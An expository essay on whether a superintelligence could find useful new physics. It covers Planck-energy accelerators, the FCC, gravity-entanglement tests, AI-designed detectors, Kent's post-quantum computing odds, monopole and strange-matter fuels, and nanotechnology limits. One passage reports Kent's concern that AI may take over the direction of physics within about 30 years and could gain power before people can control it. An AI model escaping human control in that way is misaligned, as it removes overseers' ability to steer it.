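A magnetic field *B* pushes a proton of charge *q*, moving at almost the speed of light, with a force *qcB*. Bending the proton into a circle of radius *r* takes a force *E*/*r*, where *E* is its energy. So *E* = *qcBr*, or in practical units

*E* (in GeV) ≈ 0.3 × *B* (in tesla) × *r* (in metres).

CERN designed the LHC for a magnetic field of 8.33 tesla and a bending radius of 2,804 metres. The formula gives 7,007 GeV per beam, close to the design energy of 7,000 GeV (7 TeV). The ring has a larger radius, 4.2 kilometres, because magnets bend the beam along only about two thirds of it.

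Physicists expect gravity's quantum effects to become strong at the Planck energy, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. With 16-tesla magnets, about twice as strong as the LHC's, a proton beam of that energy would need a bending radius of 2.5 × 10¹⁸ metres, or about 270 light years, and each proton would take 1,700 years to go round once.

| Machine or target | Energy per beam | Field | Bending radius |
|---|---|---|---|
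| LHC (design) | 7 TeV | 8.33 T | 2.8 km |
| Proposed proton collider at CERN | 42.5 TeV | 14 T | 10 km |
| Proposed ring of satellites | 3,100 TeV | 2 T | 5,200 km |
| Merging of three forces, in some theories | 10¹³ TeV | 16 T | 0.2 light years |
| Planck energy | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV | 16 T | 270 light years |

Danchev and colleagues, who work for the satellite company EnduroSat, propose the ring of satellites. It would orbit 1,000 kilometres up, where there is already a vacuum. At full energy its beams would radiate 162 gigawatts, so the team also considers running it at about a twelfth of full energy.

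Stronger magnets would shrink a Planck-energy machine. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (Zimmermann, 2018) calculates that a machine using the strongest magnetic fields empty space can sustain, over four billion tesla, would be about a tenth as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But charged particles radiate energy when they turn. *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy* finds that even in a ring the size of the observable universe, a Planck-energy proton would lose all its energy in 10⁻¹⁴ of a lap.

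A straight accelerator avoids this loss, and Zimmermann quotes an earlier judgement that one on the scale of the solar system is "not an inconceivable task for an advanced technological society". *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* argues that the task is impossible in principle. The particle travels so close to the speed of light that a warning signal to a steering device would hardly get ahead of it. Over a track of about 100 light years, the device would have time to move less than 10⁻²⁰ metres before the particle arrived.

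Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Zimmermann reports that the cost per GeV of building accelerators fell 200-fold in about 40 years, to 0.3 million Swiss francs for the LHC. At the LHC's cost per GeV, a single Planck-energy beam would still cost tens of billions of years of the world's output. Making it affordable would take about six more 200-fold reductions, which a superintelligence would have to find within the limits above.

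### The Future Circular Collider

CERN wants to build a bigger accelerator, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a 91-kilometre ring under France and Switzerland. CERN (2026) announced in May that its Council had adopted a strategy in which the FCC's first stage is the preferred next project. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, about $19 billion. The Council aims to decide by the end of 2028. Construction would start in the early 2030s, and the first data would arrive around 2045.

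CERN can't pay for the new collider from its normal budget and needs several billion francs from elsewhere. Private donors have pledged $1 billion, and the *FCC Week Summary* (2026) from IHEP, China's main particle physics institute, lists €3 billion in the European Union's draft budget for 2028–34. That would cover much of the gap if it survives the negotiations. But Germany, CERN's largest funder, has doubts about the cost (WinFuture, *Nachfolger des LHC*, 2026), and French communes near Geneva are refusing to approve the collider without guarantees (WRS, *New CERN collider still under consideration*, September 2026). Even a decision to build might not be final. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a collider larger than the LHC after work had begun (Canelli, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, 2026).

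The first stage would also run at lower energy than the LHC, colliding electrons with positrons at 88 to 365 GeV. It would look for new physics through small deviations in the behaviour of known particles. A second machine in the same tunnel would later collide protons. *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) puts its collision energy at 85 TeV, about six times the LHC's, its cost at 18.9 billion francs and its start in the mid-2070s.

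Amodei's exception for a bigger accelerator matters here. Magnets account for about 10 billion of the 18.9 billion francs, and the timetable depends largely on finding an affordable design for them. An AI that found a cheaper superconductor, or a better way to wind a brittle one, might save decades. AI could help less with the first stage, where digging the tunnel takes over a third of the money and the first data come 17 years after the decision.

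### Testing gravity on a table

Some questions about quantum gravity may be answerable without experiments at the Planck energy. In 2017 Sougato Bose's team, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed testing whether gravity can entangle two small objects, linking their quantum states so that neither object can be fully described on its own.

The experimenter puts each of two tiny diamonds into a superposition of two positions. This gives four combinations, and in some of them the diamonds are closer together. Gravity shifts the quantum phase of each combination by

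*φ* = *Gm*²*t*/(*ħd*),

where *d* is the distance between the diamonds and *t* is how long they stay there. For diamonds of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, held 0.2 millimetres apart for 2.5 seconds, *φ* is about 0.8 radians. The shift is much smaller when they are further apart, and this difference entangles them. The usual argument is that gravity could not do this if its field always had one definite value. Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl disputed that in 2025, arguing that such a field could also produce entanglement, so a positive result might be harder to interpret than its supporters hoped.

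Nobody can do the experiment yet. In early 2026 a group in Vienna reported quantum interference with clusters of about 7,000 sodium atoms, which are still some 30 million times too light. The smallest object whose gravitational pull physicists had measured by 2021 was a 90-milligram gold ball, which is billions of times too heavy. At masses in between, vibration, stray gas and electric forces disturb the measurements. A superintelligence could probably help a lot with these problems, since they involve design and known physics.

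If gravity does entangle the diamonds, the result will confirm what most physicists expect but give engineers nothing new to work with, because the experiment uses Newton's formula for the force. A surprise would be more interesting, but if quantum mechanics failed in heavier objects, that would more likely limit quantum computers than make new machines possible. The instruments are more likely to be useful in industry. In 2022 a team from Birmingham found a buried tunnel by measuring gravity with falling atoms, a method that relies entirely on known physics.

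### Evidence from the sky and from rare events

Some cosmic rays cause collisions at energies that nobody could afford to reach with an accelerator. In 1991 a detector in Utah recorded one with an energy of 3 × 10²⁰ eV. When a particle of energy *E* hits a proton of mass *m* at rest, the useful collision energy is about √(2*Emc*²), which for this cosmic ray is nearly 60 times that of the LHC. But particles above 10²⁰ eV arrive only about once per square kilometre per century, and they collide high in the atmosphere, far from any detector that could record the details.

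Astronomical data can still eliminate theories quickly. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from a collision between neutron stars reached Earth within two seconds of each other, after a journey of about 130 million years. They must therefore travel at the same speed to within about one part in 10¹⁵. That comparison ruled out many theories of gravity that would have explained the universe's accelerating expansion. A superintelligence in 2016 could have listed those theories and worked out the test, but it would have had to wait for the signals to reach Earth.

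Physicists can also watch a large amount of matter for very rare events. Some theories that unite the forces at around 10²⁵ eV predict that protons occasionally decay. Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water under a Japanese mountain, has seen no such decay. Danchev and colleagues cite its lower limit of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on the proton's lifetime for one of the main types of decay, which rules out the simplest of these theories. The method tests theories at energies about a trillion times higher than the LHC's without having to produce those energies, though it can't reveal the full set of particles involved. Engineers could expect little from such decays, because even at that limit a tonne of water would average one in about 70,000 years.

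Astronomy has pointed to usable physics before. In 1920 Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun fused hydrogen, since it was too old to run on any chemical fuel. But sunshine was an everyday puzzle, and Carroll challenges his critics to name one today.

### Experiments designed by AI

Gravitational-wave detectors split a laser beam between two arms several kilometres long and compare the light when it returns. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published a computer search for better detector layouts. Their program starts with a grid of lasers, mirrors and other parts, calculates how well the arrangement would detect a chosen kind of wave, and adjusts every setting at once in the direction that improves the result. It repeats this from many random starting points.

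The search produced 50 designs that outperform a planned human design for particular kinds of signal. The best would increase the observable volume of space up to 50-fold, by detecting signals from about 3.7 times as far away. These results come from simulations, and nobody has built the detectors. AI has also improved a working detector. In the same year, Google DeepMind and physicists at the American LIGO observatory reported that a controller trained in simulation had cut the noise from steadying a mirror by a factor of 30 or more.

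Krenn's program needs a person to specify the signal and evaluates each layout with known physics, so it can't design an experiment to look for an effect that nobody has described. More sensitive instruments still sometimes lead to accidental discoveries. In 1964, two radio astronomers detected the afterglow of the Big Bang while trying to remove noise from an antenna.

The shortage of collider data matters less for industry than for physics. An effect that engineers could use would probably show up in modest equipment, as radio waves and fission did. The most promising searches are therefore small experiments that look for weak forces at short range or odd behaviour in new materials. A superintelligence could design thousands of these experiments and run many at the same time.

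Each would still take time. The error from random noise shrinks with the square root of the running time, so making a measurement ten times more precise takes a hundred times as long. A one-month experiment would take about eight years unless someone found a quieter design, a kind of problem Krenn's program is already good at.

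## Undiscovered physics that would matter if it existed

Adrian Kent, a quantum physicist at Cambridge, expects more from undiscovered physics than Wilczek or Carroll do, though his hopes are for computing rather than new particles. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, he suggests that computers might become much more powerful if quantum theory turned out to be an approximation to something deeper. Carroll's argument does little to exclude this, because its limits are set by energy. Kent sees no plausible reason to expect a transformative new source of energy. The history of subatomic physics since the 1930s doesn't suggest one, and "essentially all serious theoretical ideas" about particles beyond the Standard Model don't either.

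### Kent's odds

| Hypothesis | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Gravity is not quantum | 0.25 |
| "Post-quantum" measurements are possible | 0.1 |
| They make computing much more powerful, in theory | 0.04 |
| They do so in the medium term | 0.01 |
| There are new laws connected with consciousness | 0.2 |
| These make computing much more powerful, in theory | 0.12 |
| They do so in the medium term | 0.01 |

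A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Measuring a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the combination. A post-quantum measurement would reveal more about the combination than a single 0 or 1.

Kent has three main reasons for taking such possibilities seriously. First, quantum theory predicts what observers will see without defining what an observer is, and he thinks solving this problem will probably require new physics. Second, there is no evidence that gravity is quantum. If it isn't, a particle's gravitational field might carry information about its quantum state that no ordinary measurement could extract. Table-top gravity experiments could test some such theories. Third, consciousness seems well adapted to survival, which would be hard to explain if it had no effect on matter. He accepts that current physics describes living creatures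 very well, so any such effect must be subtle.

Kent acknowledges that most physicists think post-quantum measurements are less likely than he does. Some argue that such measurements would contradict the rest of quantum theory, which implies that nothing done to one isolated system can affect another. Kent replies that no system is fully isolated, because all matter affects all other matter through gravity. The physicist Renato Renner has bet 100 cases of wine against one of Kent's that physics won't go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040. At those odds, Kent should take the bet if he thinks the chance is above about 1%, so taking it is much weaker evidence of his confidence than the 0.1 in the table.

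The credences are judgements rather than calculations, and Kent defends them partly by noting that scientists have usually been overconfident in the theories of their day. But quantum theory has passed every test so far, and experiments have ruled out so many versions of its best-studied rival that he now thinks that rival is very likely wrong.

### Finding one answer in 10³⁰

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that if a system starts in a combination of two states, each part evolves as it would alone and the results add up. *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems* (Abrams and Lloyd, 1998) showed that if this were slightly wrong, a computer could quickly solve any problem whose answers are quick to check, including many scheduling and design problems that now take far too long.

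Suppose there are 2ⁿ possible answers, *s* of which are correct. Their first method works like this:

1. Put *n* qubits into an equal combination of all the possible answers.
2. Check all of them in one operation, and record the result in an extra qubit as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Reverse the first step and measure the *n* qubits. If every one gives 0, which happens at least a quarter of the time when correct answers are rare, the extra qubit is left in a combination of 0 and 1 in the ratio (2ⁿ − *s*) to *s*. Otherwise, start again.
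4. Apply a nonlinear operation repeatedly to make the small part grow.
5. Measure the extra qubit.

With 100 qubits and one correct answer, the "1" part of the extra qubit's state is about 10⁻³⁰ times as large as the "0" part after the third step. A measurement would give 1 with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so it would almost certainly miss the answer.

The states of a qubit correspond to points on a sphere. Ordinary quantum operations rotate the sphere, so they can't change the angle between two points. A nonlinear operation would stretch the sphere, which can change the angle. If each stretch doubles the angle between the states for "no correct answer" and "one correct answer", about 100 stretches are enough to tell them apart. Checking the answers one at a time could take 10³⁰ steps, and the best method for an ordinary quantum computer would take about 10¹⁵.

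But stretching also magnifies mistakes. A stray rotation of 10⁻³⁰ at the start would look like a correct answer. In 2025 physicists at Oxford reported a record low of about one error in 6.7 million operations on a single qubit, which is still far too high. Standard error correction wouldn't necessarily help, because it relies on quantum mechanics being linear.

Abrams and Lloyd give a second method, which groups the possible answers into pairs. If either member of a pair is marked as correct, a nonlinear operation marks both. Each round doubles the number of marks, so after 100 rounds every possible answer has one. They say this method appears to tolerate small errors, at least in a nonlinear theory proposed by Steven Weinberg. Kent still thinks it unlikely that any real theory would allow the almost infinite precision that perfect versions of these machines need, but he finds a smaller improvement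 over quantum computing more plausible.

Even a weak nonlinearity in quantum mechanics might be enough for fast searches if engineers could control it. In 1989 a team led by John Bollinger tested Weinberg's nonlinear theory on beryllium ions and found that any nonlinear shift in energy was below about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ eV. A shift just under that limit would take nearly eight hours to change a qubit's phase by one radian, so 100 rounds might take about a month. That would be very fast for a search of 10³⁰ possibilities, if the qubits could stay coherent that long.

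There are good reasons to doubt that any such nonlinearity exists. According to *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would let people use entangled particles to send messages faster than light. Abrams and Lloyd themselves thought that quantum mechanics was probably exactly linear, and suggested treating the absurd power of their machine as further evidence. Engineers also can't get the same power by imitating the nonlinear operation with ordinary measurements. *Nonunitary quantum circuit* shows that the imitation succeeds only by chance and takes about 6ⁿ attempts, more than the 2ⁿ needed to check every answer.

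### Magnetic monopoles that destroy protons

The magnetic monopole, a hypothetical isolated north or south magnetic pole, might be one of the exceptions that Kent's "essentially all" allows. Many theories that unite the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces predict monopoles, but nobody has reliably detected one.

Curtis Callan and Valery Rubakov independently worked out in the early 1980s that a monopole could turn a passing proton into a positron and a pion, and remain unchanged. The known forces forbid this because they conserve baryon number, but the forces inside a monopole would not conserve it. *Callan-Rubakov Effect and Higher Charge Monopoles* (2021) gives the usual explanation, that some low-energy particles can penetrate the magnetic field and reach the monopole's core. *Bring Your Own Instanton* (2026) instead concludes that the reaction happens in the fields around the core,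 without the particles reaching it. Theorists still have trouble making the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one.

A pion decays into photons and the positron annihilates with an electron, so nearly all of the proton's 938 MeV would become usable energy.

| Reaction | Share of the fuel's mass released |
|---|---|
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.1% |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion | 0.4% |
| Neutrons absorbed by strange matter, if it is stable | about 1.5–3% |
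| Proton decay catalysed by a monopole | nearly 100% |

The power depends on the cross-section, the effective target area that a monopole presents to each proton. *Magnetic monopoles revisited* (2020) gives this as about *σ*₀*c*/*v*, where *v* is the relative speed and *σ*₀ is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres. The number of decays per second is the density of protons and neutrons, *n*, times the cross-section times the speed, so the speed cancels and the power is

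*P* = *nσ*₀*cE*,

where *E* is the energy from each decay. In water this comes to about 3 milliwatts per monopole, or about a tenth of that if only the hydrogen nuclei take part. Carrigan (1985), in *Exotic Particle Catalysis*, similarly estimates a milliwatt. He describes a reactor made of a sphere of water or liquid hydrogen several metres across, which a trillion monopoles would heat with a gigawatt of power. It would use about a third of a kilogram of matter a year.

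Holding the monopoles in place might be fairly easy. At a typical predicted mass of 10¹⁶ GeV, each would weigh about 18 billionths of a gram. Without support it would sink towards the centre of the Earth, but a magnetic field of about 0.05 tesla would hold it up. However, a monopole that captured a proton would become positively charged and repel other protons, which might slow the reaction severely.

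The main obstacle is obtaining the monopoles. The energy in one monopole's mass is about half a kilowatt-hour, but an accelerator would have to concentrate it in a single collision with about a trillion times the energy of an LHC collision. Even if a factory made monopoles with perfect efficiency, one that produced a milliwatt of power would take about fifty years to generate the energy used to make it.

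People would therefore have to collect monopoles left over from the Big Bang. A monopole crossing a large detector should make protons decay along its path. Ambrosio, Antolini and colleagues looked for these decays with the MACRO detector under an Italian mountain and found none (*Search for Nucleon Decays induced by GUT Magnetic Monopoles*). *Non-collider searches for stable massive particles* (2014) combines several searches and puts the upper limit on their flux at about 10⁻¹⁶ per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle). That allows at most about 100 monopoles a year to fall on each square kilometre. Most would pass straight through the Earth, and even if someone caught every one that hit it, collecting a trillion could take twenty years.

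Astronomers have found much tighter limits, because neutron stars would trap monopoles and glow more brightly than they do. *Magnetic Monopoles* points out a weaker limit, which is that monopoles inside the Earth can't release more heat than reaches the surface. That heat flow is about 47 terawatts, more than twice the world's energy use, so by this limit the Earth's core could in principle hold a useful supply, although nobody can reach it.

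Carrigan also considered free quarks, which could catalyse fusion as muons do but would not decay. A few grams might supply a good fraction of American energy. George Zweig, one of the two physicists who first proposed quarks, had given a talk on this but, on his lawyer's advice, refused to publish it. Nobody has confirmed a free quark, and according to the accepted theory of the strong force, quarks can't be separated. But an undiscovered stable particle with a suitable negative charge could also catalyse fusion, so such a particle would have an obvious use.

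### Strange matter as a fuel

Strange matter would be a dense mixture of up, down and strange quarks. It needs no new fundamental law, because the Standard Model already determines whether it is stable, but physicists can't do the calculation. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) judges that the likely values of the relevant quantities tend to count against stability.

Strange matter might be stable because two identical quarks can't occupy the same state. In a dense mixture of only up and down quarks, each extra quark has to go into a higher energy level. Strange quarks have their own low levels, and filling these can save more energy than the strange quark's extra mass adds. *Physics and Astrophysics of Strange Quark Matter* (Madsen) calculates that, if this extra mass is ignored, strange matter could have an energy as low as 829 MeV for every three quarks, compared with 930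 MeV for each proton or neutron in iron. Ordinary nuclei wouldn't turn into strange matter by themselves, because dozens of quarks in an iron nucleus would have to become strange at the same time.

If strange matter is stable, a lump with a positive charge would repel nuclei but absorb neutrons. In the talk *Production of Metastable Strange-Quark Droplets in Relativistic Heavy-Ion Collisions* (1986), Gordon Shaw, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, called such a lump "the ultimate energy source" because it would grow and give off energy as it absorbed neutrons. He and his colleagues developed the idea of growing strange matter in a 1989 article in *Nature*.

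*Search for Strange Matter by Heavy Ion Activation* (Perillo Isaac, Chan and colleagues) gives 5 to 20 MeV as the amount by which strange matter could bind each particle more strongly than ordinary nuclei do. A free neutron has about 9 MeV more energy than one in iron, so absorbing it would release roughly 15 to 30 MeV. Accelerators use around 40 MeV of beam energy to knock each neutron out of a heavy metal target, so supplying neutrons this way would lose energy. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons, one of which is needed to continue the chain reaction. Even if strange matter absorbed all the rest, it would add only about 10–20% to the 200 MeV from each fission. A fusion plant would gain proportionally more but needs its neutrons to make tritium. Shaw's phrase therefore seems too strong unless the binding is close to Madsen's most favourable case, where each neutron would release about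 110 MeV.

Small lumps of strange matter, called strangelets, are less stable than large ones. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (Das, 2025) puts the smallest stable strangelet at 50 to 200 times the mass of a proton in one model. In another model, strange matter decays within about 100 nanoseconds, which would make it useless as a fuel.

Physicists have looked for strangelets in many places without finding any. Perillo Isaac and colleagues fired xenon nuclei at a meteorite, nickel ore from deep underground and lunar soil. A strangelet that absorbed a nucleus would have given off a burst of gamma rays. In *Search for stable Strange Quark Matter in lunar soil* (2009), Han, Ashenfelter and colleagues used an accelerator to sort lunar material by mass. They put the abundance of strangelets with the same charge as an oxygen nucleus below one in 10¹⁶.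 *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025) reports that searches in heavy-ion collisions at CERN and with the PAMELA satellite instrument also found none.

These limits don't settle the question. *General relativistic hydrodynamic simulations of binary strange star mergers* (2024) calculates that if collisions between strange stars scattered small strangelets through the galaxy, experiments should have detected them. But such collisions might be rare, or the strangelets might be too heavy and scarce for these experiments to detect. *Strange quark matter as dark matter* (2024) suggests looking for asteroids too dense to be ordinary rock or metal.

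### The energy in dark matter and dark energy

There is certainly undiscovered physics behind dark matter, and plenty of dark matter passes through the Earth. Its local density is about 0.4 GeV per cubic centimetre, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ joules per cubic metre, counting the energy in its mass. The Sun carries us through it at about 220 kilometres per second. The energy crossing each square metre is therefore

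6.4 × 10⁻⁵ J/m³ × 2.2 × 10⁵ m/s ≈ 14 watts.

A perfect dark-matter collector would produce about 1% as much power per square metre as sunlight delivers above the atmosphere. A solar panel in a sunny place averages about 40 watts per square metre over day and night, nearly three times as much as the collector. The collector's output would exceed the power of sunlight only beyond about the orbit of Saturn.

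A perfect collector would also have to turn the dark matter's entire mass into energy. If it only stopped the particles, it would get their kinetic energy, about 4 millionths of a watt per square metre. Even stopping them would be very hard. For dark-matter particles with about 40 times the proton's mass, limits published in 2024 by the LZ experiment in South Dakota imply that fewer than one in a billion would hit anything while passing through the Earth.

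Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is much more dilute. Its density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre, or half a joule per cubic kilometre. All the dark energy in a volume the size of the Earth would meet the world's energy demand for about 0.03 seconds. If its density is the same everywhere and never changes, it has no lower energy state to fall into, so there is no known way to extract any of it. Kent mentions recent hints that dark energy does vary. That would be a major discovery in cosmology, but each cubic kilometre would still contain only about half a joule.

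### Weighing a small chance of a very large effect

Kent argued in 2000, writing about strangelets, that an unlikely discovery can deserve attention if its impact is large enough, because what matters is probability times impact. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might convert the whole Earth. Physicists had defended collider experiments by calculating that the chance of such a disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplied by the world's population, that upper limit allows an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* says that any stable strangelets would most likely be positive. But anyone who counts a small chance of stable strange matter as a possible benefit should count the danger too.

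Kent applies the same reasoning to computing. He assumes that humans may have only about 30 years left to direct fundamental physics before AI takes over. He would prefer people to discover any post-quantum computing while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards. His argument depends on people being able to steer AI well, and he admits that experts disagree about whether they can. An earlier discovery could also give people more powerful AI before they know how to control it.

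He also warns about Pascal's mugging, named after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment. If the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to justify paying, and anyone can invent another such promise. Kent responds that people need a credible lower limit on *p*, an upper limit on *I*, and a survey of other possibilities with a similar product. He says he doesn't have definitive answers for his own proposal.

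The value of research into post-quantum computing depends heavily on *p*, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the technology would add 1% to the world's output for ten years, worth about $12 trillion, and that a research programme would raise the chance of getting it by a tenth of its current level. The programme would be worth $12 billion at Kent's 1%, but only $12 million if the probability were a thousand times smaller. Kent thinks that even the smaller probability might justify the research, because he counts effects on the whole future of intelligence. On economic value alone, a $100 million programme would be well worth funding at 1% but not at the lower probability, and no current evidence can show which is right.

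Much of the search doesn't require such a decision. Companies are already building larger quantum computers for other reasons, which will test quantum theory in states that nobody has made before. Detectors built to study neutrinos and proton decay can also be used to search for monopoles at little extra cost.

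## What could be built with no new laws

Many science fiction inventions need no new laws of physics, only engineering that nobody has managed yet. Others would break well-tested laws, and a few depend on physics that is still unknown.

### What the known laws forbid, allow and leave open

Well-tested law forbids signals faster than light, AISafety.info's example of what new physics might allow. Suppose a signal covers a distance *x* at a speed *u* greater than *c*. According to special relativity, an observer moving the same way at speed *v* measures the time between sending and arrival as

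*t*′ = (*x*/*u*)(1 − *uv*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

This is negative if *v* is greater than *c*²/*u*. If a signal travelled at twice the speed of light, anyone moving faster than half the speed of light would find that it arrived before it left. Two people in relative motion could use such signals to get answers before they asked the questions. Entangled particles can't carry such signals, because each experimenter sees only random results until the two compare them by ordinary means.

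Perpetual motion is also forbidden. A machine that created energy would violate the conservation of energy, which Emmy Noether proved in 1918 follows from the laws of physics staying the same over time. A machine that turned the heat of its surroundings entirely into work would break the second law of thermodynamics. That law is statistical, but the chance of one joule of room-temperature heat turning into work by accident is only about one in 10 to the power of 10²⁰.

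Known physics allows molecular manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding molecules into place, but nobody has done it. Living cells do something similar when they join amino acids into proteins in the order a gene specifies. Cells also show that self-copying factories are possible, since the bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how an artificial version could copy itself, using a description of itself that it both follows and copies. A 1980 NASA study outlined a 100-tonne lunar factory that would take about a year to copy itself. Nobody has built one, partly because a factory that makes all its own parts would have to make computer chips.

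Very long healthy lives also require no new laws of physics. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't make ageing inevitable, because a body takes in food, uses some of the energy for repairs and gives off heat. Some bowhead whales live for over 200 years. In rich countries about one ten-year-old in 10,000 dies each year, so people who kept that death rate throughout life would live for about 10,000 years on average. Nobody knows enough biology to keep the death rate that low as people age.

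Most warp drive designs depend on unknown physics. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble of space that contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. The ship could travel faster than light overall because it never outruns light within the bubble. But Einstein's equations require such a bubble to have negative energy, meaning less energy than empty space. Quantum theory allows small amounts of negative energy. Between two metal plates a micrometre apart, the energy density is about −4 × 10⁻⁴ joules per cubic metre, but the mass of the plates contributes about 10²⁰ joules per cubic metre of metal, so the total is still positive. No one knows how to make large amounts of negative energy, or whether that is possible. A design published in 2024 needs only positive energy, but it travels slower than light and requires a shell 40 metres across with more than twice the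 mass of Jupiter.

### How far technology is from the limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, so they receive at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

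In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that switching a logic gate takes 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, about 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. But they estimate that CMOS, the standard chip technology, can become only about 200 times more efficient than it was in 2023. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has since 2000, chips will reach that limit in about twenty years.

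One reason is reliability. Heat flips a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier that protects it. Keeping errors below one in 10²⁰ takes a barrier of 46*kT*, about 66 times Landauer's minimum. Wires are a larger problem, because charging one takes energy proportional to its length and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues give about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules for sending a bit across a chip, four times as much as a 16-bit calculation. Engineers can't lower the voltage much further, because an ordinary transistor at room temperature needs at least 0.06 volts for each tenfold reduction in leakage.

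Ordinary memory can't reach Landauer's limit just by working slowly. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment on silicon cells in which the researchers could count single electrons. They missed the limit even with practically unlimited time, because they couldn't start the cells in thermal equilibrium. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes much of the excess heat in memory circuits to discharging the capacitors that store the bits. Other researchers have tested the limit successfully with tiny beads and magnets, so these problems are specific to this type of memory. The limit also applies only to erasing, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run backwards, could in principle use less energy per step.

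Solar cells have much less room to improve. Light with less energy than a cell's band gap passes through, and any energy above the gap turns into heat. A cell with a single band gap can therefore convert at most about 34% of ordinary sunlight into electricity. Stacking materials with different gaps raises the limit, and the thermodynamic limit for any device is about 93%. Typical new panels manage about 23%, so even a perfect device would give only about four times as much power. Installing more panels could add far more power than improving them. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, panels covering an area the size of Spain would match the world's present energy use.

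Materials are in between. Ordinary steel breaks at about 0.5 billion pascals (GPa), mostly because defects let rows of atoms slip past each other. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, withstood about 130 GPa in a 2008 experiment on tiny flawless samples.

| Technology | Now | Limit or best measured value | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per erased bit | 35,000 to 35 million times |
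| Solar panels | about 23% | about 93% | 4 times |
| Strongest commercial carbon fibres | 7–8 GPa | 130 GPa | about 17 times |
| Structural steel | about 0.5 GPa | 130 GPa | about 260 times |

A factor of 17 can decide whether a machine is practical. A space elevator would hang a cable from above geostationary orbit down to the equator, and the cable would have to be thickest at that orbit to support the weight below. If it were made of carbon fibre with a strength of 7 GPa, its cross-section there would need to be about 250,000 times larger than at the ground. With graphene's strength, the ratio would be 2.3, before any safety margin. But the cable would have to be almost free of defects over tens of thousands of kilometres, and the graphene samples were only about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The American engineer Eric Drexler makes the general point in Edge's *Drexler's Law* that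 technology approaching the limits of physics must build with atomic precision.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler uses the term exploratory engineering for working out what devices the known laws permit before anyone can make them. His model is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Fourmilab, the website of the programmer John Walker, recounts that Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that rockets burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, with no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance. The central formula is

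*m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(Δ*v*/*v*ₑ),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the rocket's mass with and without fuel, Δ*v* is the total change in speed it needs and *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust. For an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres per second and a Δ*v* of 9.4, which allows for gravity and air resistance, the ratio is about 8. Seven eighths of the rocket must be fuel, which is difficult but possible. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later.

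Drexler applied the method to molecular manufacturing in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Phoenix quotes its rules for rejecting proposals in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. No device may violate the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those that accepted physics describes. The aim is to find a lower bound on what is possible, so a design can be clumsy as long as it would work. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, that his proposal doesn't include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

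*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists machines that would perform a million operations a second and together assemble a kilogram of material in under 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. A kilogram of carbon has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would take over a trillion years. Finishing in three hours would take 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. At four million atoms each, the size of Drexler's design, they would weigh only about 0.4 grams in total. Drexler's logic gates would use less than 10⁻²¹ joules, which is below Landauer's minimum, so they would require reversible computing.

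*Nanosystems* also describes factories that double their own capital in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one kilogram would grow to about a billion tonnes in forty doublings, which would take less than five days, but energy would run short first. Even if making each kilogram took only a million joules, which is optimistic, the last doubling would need more than twice the power the whole world now uses.

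Experiments on this path have barely started. IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 a Japanese group removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. Rintamaki counts moving atoms like this as the first of five milestones. The next four are a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and a visible object, and Rintamaki describes no experiment that has reached any of them.

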